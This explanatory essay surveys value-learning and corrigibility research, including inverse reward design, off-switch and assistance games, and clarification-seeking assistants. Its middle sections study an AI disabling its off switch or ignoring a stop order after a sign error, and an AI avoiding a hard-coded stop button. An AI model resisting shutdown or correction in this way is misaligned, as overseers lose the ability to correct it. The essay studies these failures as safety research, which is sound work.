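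One student said that the tree forced them to imagine more people's points of view. This may remind a designer who judges for a large public that users differ, but the designer is still imagining what they think, and asking landlords would be better. The tree itself also depends on intuition. A language model wrote the options, and Ye and colleagues adjusted the tree with the help of one alignment researcher, so it leaves out any reading that the model didn't generate and the researchers didn't think of.

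### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers will still overlook things, so it helps if the system doesn't take their instructions too literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she considered, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere.

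In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target across dirt paths and lawns. She rewards it for getting there quickly and penalises it for driving on grass. Rob then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that took it literally might drive straight in.

With inverse reward design, Rob considers many reward functions that Alice might have had in mind. For each one, it estimates how likely she would have been to write what she actually wrote:

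$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true reward, under } w^*, \text{ of what } \tilde{w} \text{ makes Rob do in } \tilde{M}\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the reward function she wrote, $w^*$ is a candidate for the true one, $\tilde{M}$ is the world she had in mind, and $\beta$ is how good a designer Rob takes her to be.

Suppose Rob starts with three equally likely candidates for what Alice values. In the first, grass is bad and lava is harmless. In the second, grass is bad and lava is deadly. In the third, grass is good and lava is harmless. Alice could have written a rule that avoids grass or one that seeks it. In her world of dirt and grass, the avoiding rule leads to behaviour worth 3 if she dislikes grass and 1 if she likes it, and the seeking rule does the reverse. With $\beta$ = 1, she would write the avoiding rule with probability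 88% if she dislikes grass and 12% if she likes it. She wrote the avoiding rule, so the candidates now have probabilities of 47%, 47% and 6%. Rob has learned that Alice probably dislikes grass, but nothing about lava, because her world didn't contain any.

Rob then chooses the route that does best under the worst of the plausible candidates, which means going around the lava. It can't average the candidates, because it would then behave exactly as if it were certain of the average. In simulations, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even when they had no category for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted every square into a known type of terrain. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots, and the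 sorting made it harder for the others to work out which reward functions fitted Alice's and how unsure to be about them.

The method would also have helped Maya, whose assistant's designers forgot about her friends. Suppose they had considered only weeks with up to five hours of exercise. Within that range, more exercise is better whether she values exercise alone or friends as well, so the assistant can't tell which the designers meant. Beyond five hours, more exercise is better only if she values exercise alone. A cautious assistant would stop at five hours, which happens to give her the best week she can have.

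But the assistant would stop only if time with friends was on its list of things that might matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't work well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward function. Someone therefore has to imagine what people could care about, but doesn't have to judge how much they care, so the task is easier to do by intuition. The method also assumes that designers make fairly simple, random mistakes, but designers share many of the mistakes that matter. Caution would also make Rob avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The researchers hope future robots will ask the designer about such things.

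### When a system gains by deferring

A system that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to let that person correct it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Both therefore gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, without any extra rule requiring it.

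*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small version of the game to work out when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Suppose Maya's assistant could move a dinner with friends to make room for a gym class. It assigns a 70% chance to the change being worth 4 to her and a 30% chance to it being worth −6. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. If the assistant waits and Maya always chooses correctly, she will allow the change only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. The paper proves that a robot always gains by waiting if the person chooses rationally and the robot assigns some chance to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

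People make mistakes, though, and the table shows what happens if Maya sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| Assistant's belief that the change is good | Go ahead | Wait, Maya never errs | Wait, she errs 20% of the time | Wait, she errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.88 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.16 | 2.35 |

The less certain assistant should wait if Maya is wrong less than about 40% of the time, and the nearly certain one only if she is wrong less than about 1.5% of the time. Not waiting is sometimes sensible, since a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an assistant that is wrongly certain will treat an adult the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people aren't fully rational, a system will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about what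 they want.

Making a system uncertain about what people value doesn't protect against a mistake that the system hasn't considered. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a system that can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. A programmer gets a sign wrong, so the system values the bad outcome at +54. Even if the system doesn't know which case it is in, the gamble now looks better than the safe action in both, so nothing the human says can change its choice, including an order to stop. A slightly wrong model of how people behave could cause a similar problem.

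Carey thinks designers should rely on fewer parts being correct. They could hard-code the system to stop when told to, so that safety depends on one small module that engineers can verify rather than on a complete model of human values. In his example, this works until the system finds a way to avoid the point where anyone can press the stop button, so a hard-coded stop doesn't make a faulty system safe by itself.

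An ordinary misunderstanding can have a similar effect. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Once two blocks are stacked, the first shape needs the next block at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot assumes that the person places blocks as she would when working alone, it will judge a block at the side only twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. A robot that began more than two-thirds sure of the second shape will still favour it, and will build it whatever she does. Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot instead assume she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she would have placed a block on top to show this, so a block at the side indicates the first.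 Other researchers worry that such a robot depends more on assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it also responds more to what people do, which gives them more control.

Deferring can also lead to worse results when the system knows something the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files and can see whether the code is for the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the user knows which version she has. Code for the new version crashes a computer running the old one, while code for the old version does little harm on a computer running the new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair's average payoff is at most 1. If it runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version, they average 1.75. Garber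 and colleagues prove that the assistant could safely leave every decision to the user if it could tell her everything it had seen. Sharing everything would be difficult for a system that knows far more than its users.

Assistance games can now handle much more complicated goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work considered around ten possible goals or fewer, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. Serving many people at once is harder than handling this many goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that impossibility theorems about voting apply when one robot serves people with different values, and that people may misrepresent what they want to influence the robot. Keeping a system uncertain about what people want therefore helps mainly with unfamiliar situations and high stakes, and much less when a designer has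 to choose one rule for millions of users.

### Asking for less

Christiano distinguishes ambitious value learning, where a system learns what someone wants from the long-term future, from narrow value learning, where it learns only what the person is trying to do now. A narrow assistant might learn that Maya wants to fit in three gym sessions this week without canceling on anyone. An ambitious one would try to learn what a good life is for her and arrange her year accordingly. The narrow assistant doesn't need a complete account of her mistakes, and she can usually see within days if it got something wrong.

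She can also usually answer questions about what she wants this week. Whether the assistant should ask depends on how much the answer would help. Among the chatbot users who have had a bad day, 60% want advice and 40% want sympathy. Suppose the right reply is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, and having to read and answer a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing advice is then worth 0.6 on average, and asking is worth 0.9. But if a user who gets the wrong reply can say so and get the right one, losing only 0.2 in the process, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly better than asking.

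*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action. In tests of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. General-purpose reasoning agents asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned, although they weren't good at judging when a question would help.

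Newer models don't necessarily ask for clarification more often either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on placing pieces according to people's instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns with text, compared with 1.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.8% for the later GPT-5.5. All three asked more often when they were less sure which piece the person meant, and their questions almost always named the piece causing the confusion.

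These systems still rely heavily on intuitive judgement. The users in the household tests were language models following a description of what they wanted, and the assistant used a language model's guesses about people to predict their answers. The designers also have to decide how annoying a question is. A narrow request also relies on many unstated assumptions, such as that Maya wouldn't want her assistant to lie to the gym to get her a place.

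Asking less of a system reduces the stakes of each mistake and keeps the system closer to familiar situations. It doesn't prevent effects that appear only when many people use the system. A news feed can correctly predict the next story each reader wants and still leave most of them worse informed. Narrow preferences also become harder to separate from ambitious ones as jobs get bigger. An assistant that runs a company for a year has to make decisions about staff, customers and competitors that its owner never discussed.

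### What people would want after reflection

An ambitious system needs some standard for what people want, such as what they would endorse on reflection. Using reflection as the standard avoids treating a hasty answer as final, and in principle people could reflect on situations nobody has met before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that people can reflect in many ways, which may lead to different conclusions, and that someone must choose between them.

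Leo might decide to give up cake after a month of conversations with his doctor, or decide that his guilt was the mistake after a month with friends who love food. In either case, he would have thought carefully and known the same facts about sugar. A designer who says that Leo *really* wants to give up cake has judged which process suits him, and reflection was supposed to replace that kind of judgement. Leo could choose the process himself, but he would have to do so using his current values, which he hasn't yet reflected on.

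Someone also has to decide when to stop the reflection. One student in the multiverse study first wanted an assistant to refuse to polish an essay that called colonisation a blessing for indigenous people, then thought that polishing it would be fine for a class exercise. The student went back to wanting a refusal after realising that people could use this exception as a workaround. If the session had ended halfway through, the student's considered view would have been the opposite. Another student said that greater clarity had made them less confident.

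Reflection is still useful despite these objections. If Leo reaches the same conclusion by every reasonable route, the choice of route doesn't matter. When the routes lead to different conclusions, Irving and Askell suggest that a system should choose an action that is acceptable under all of them, or leave the matter to further human discussion. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but not for a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. Designers still have to recognise which kind of case they are in.

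### Checking a single decision

Armstrong's practical advice is more modest than these methods. He asks programmers to notice where their own judgement has entered a system and to consider whether other people would share it. He expects this to make systems work better in new situations and with new people.

Suppose a team is building a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Last month a user mentioned her divorce, and the team has to decide whether the chatbot should ask, unprompted, how she is getting on. Everyone on the team thinks this would be kind. They have relied on their own judgement in at least two ways, by assuming that people want from software what they want from a friend, and by planning to count the feature as a success if test conversations feel caring.

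To find out whether others agree, the team surveys 200 users who have told the chatbot about something painful, and 130 say they would like it to ask. The team was right about the majority, but 35% disagree, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Most of the 200 have never used a chatbot that does this, so the team also runs a two-week trial and surveys them again. Suppose the answers stay about the same.

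The team then considers how much harm a mistake could do. With 65% in favour, asking everyone is worthwhile only if an unwanted question does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as a welcome one does good. An unwanted question might only irritate most users, but someone else could be looking at the screen, such as a husband who doesn't yet know about the divorce, and the chatbot can't take the question back. So when a user first mentions something painful, the team has the chatbot ask whether she would like it to bring the subject up again, and it does so only if she says yes. Somebody still has to decide what counts as painful, so the team lets users add topics it didn't think of.
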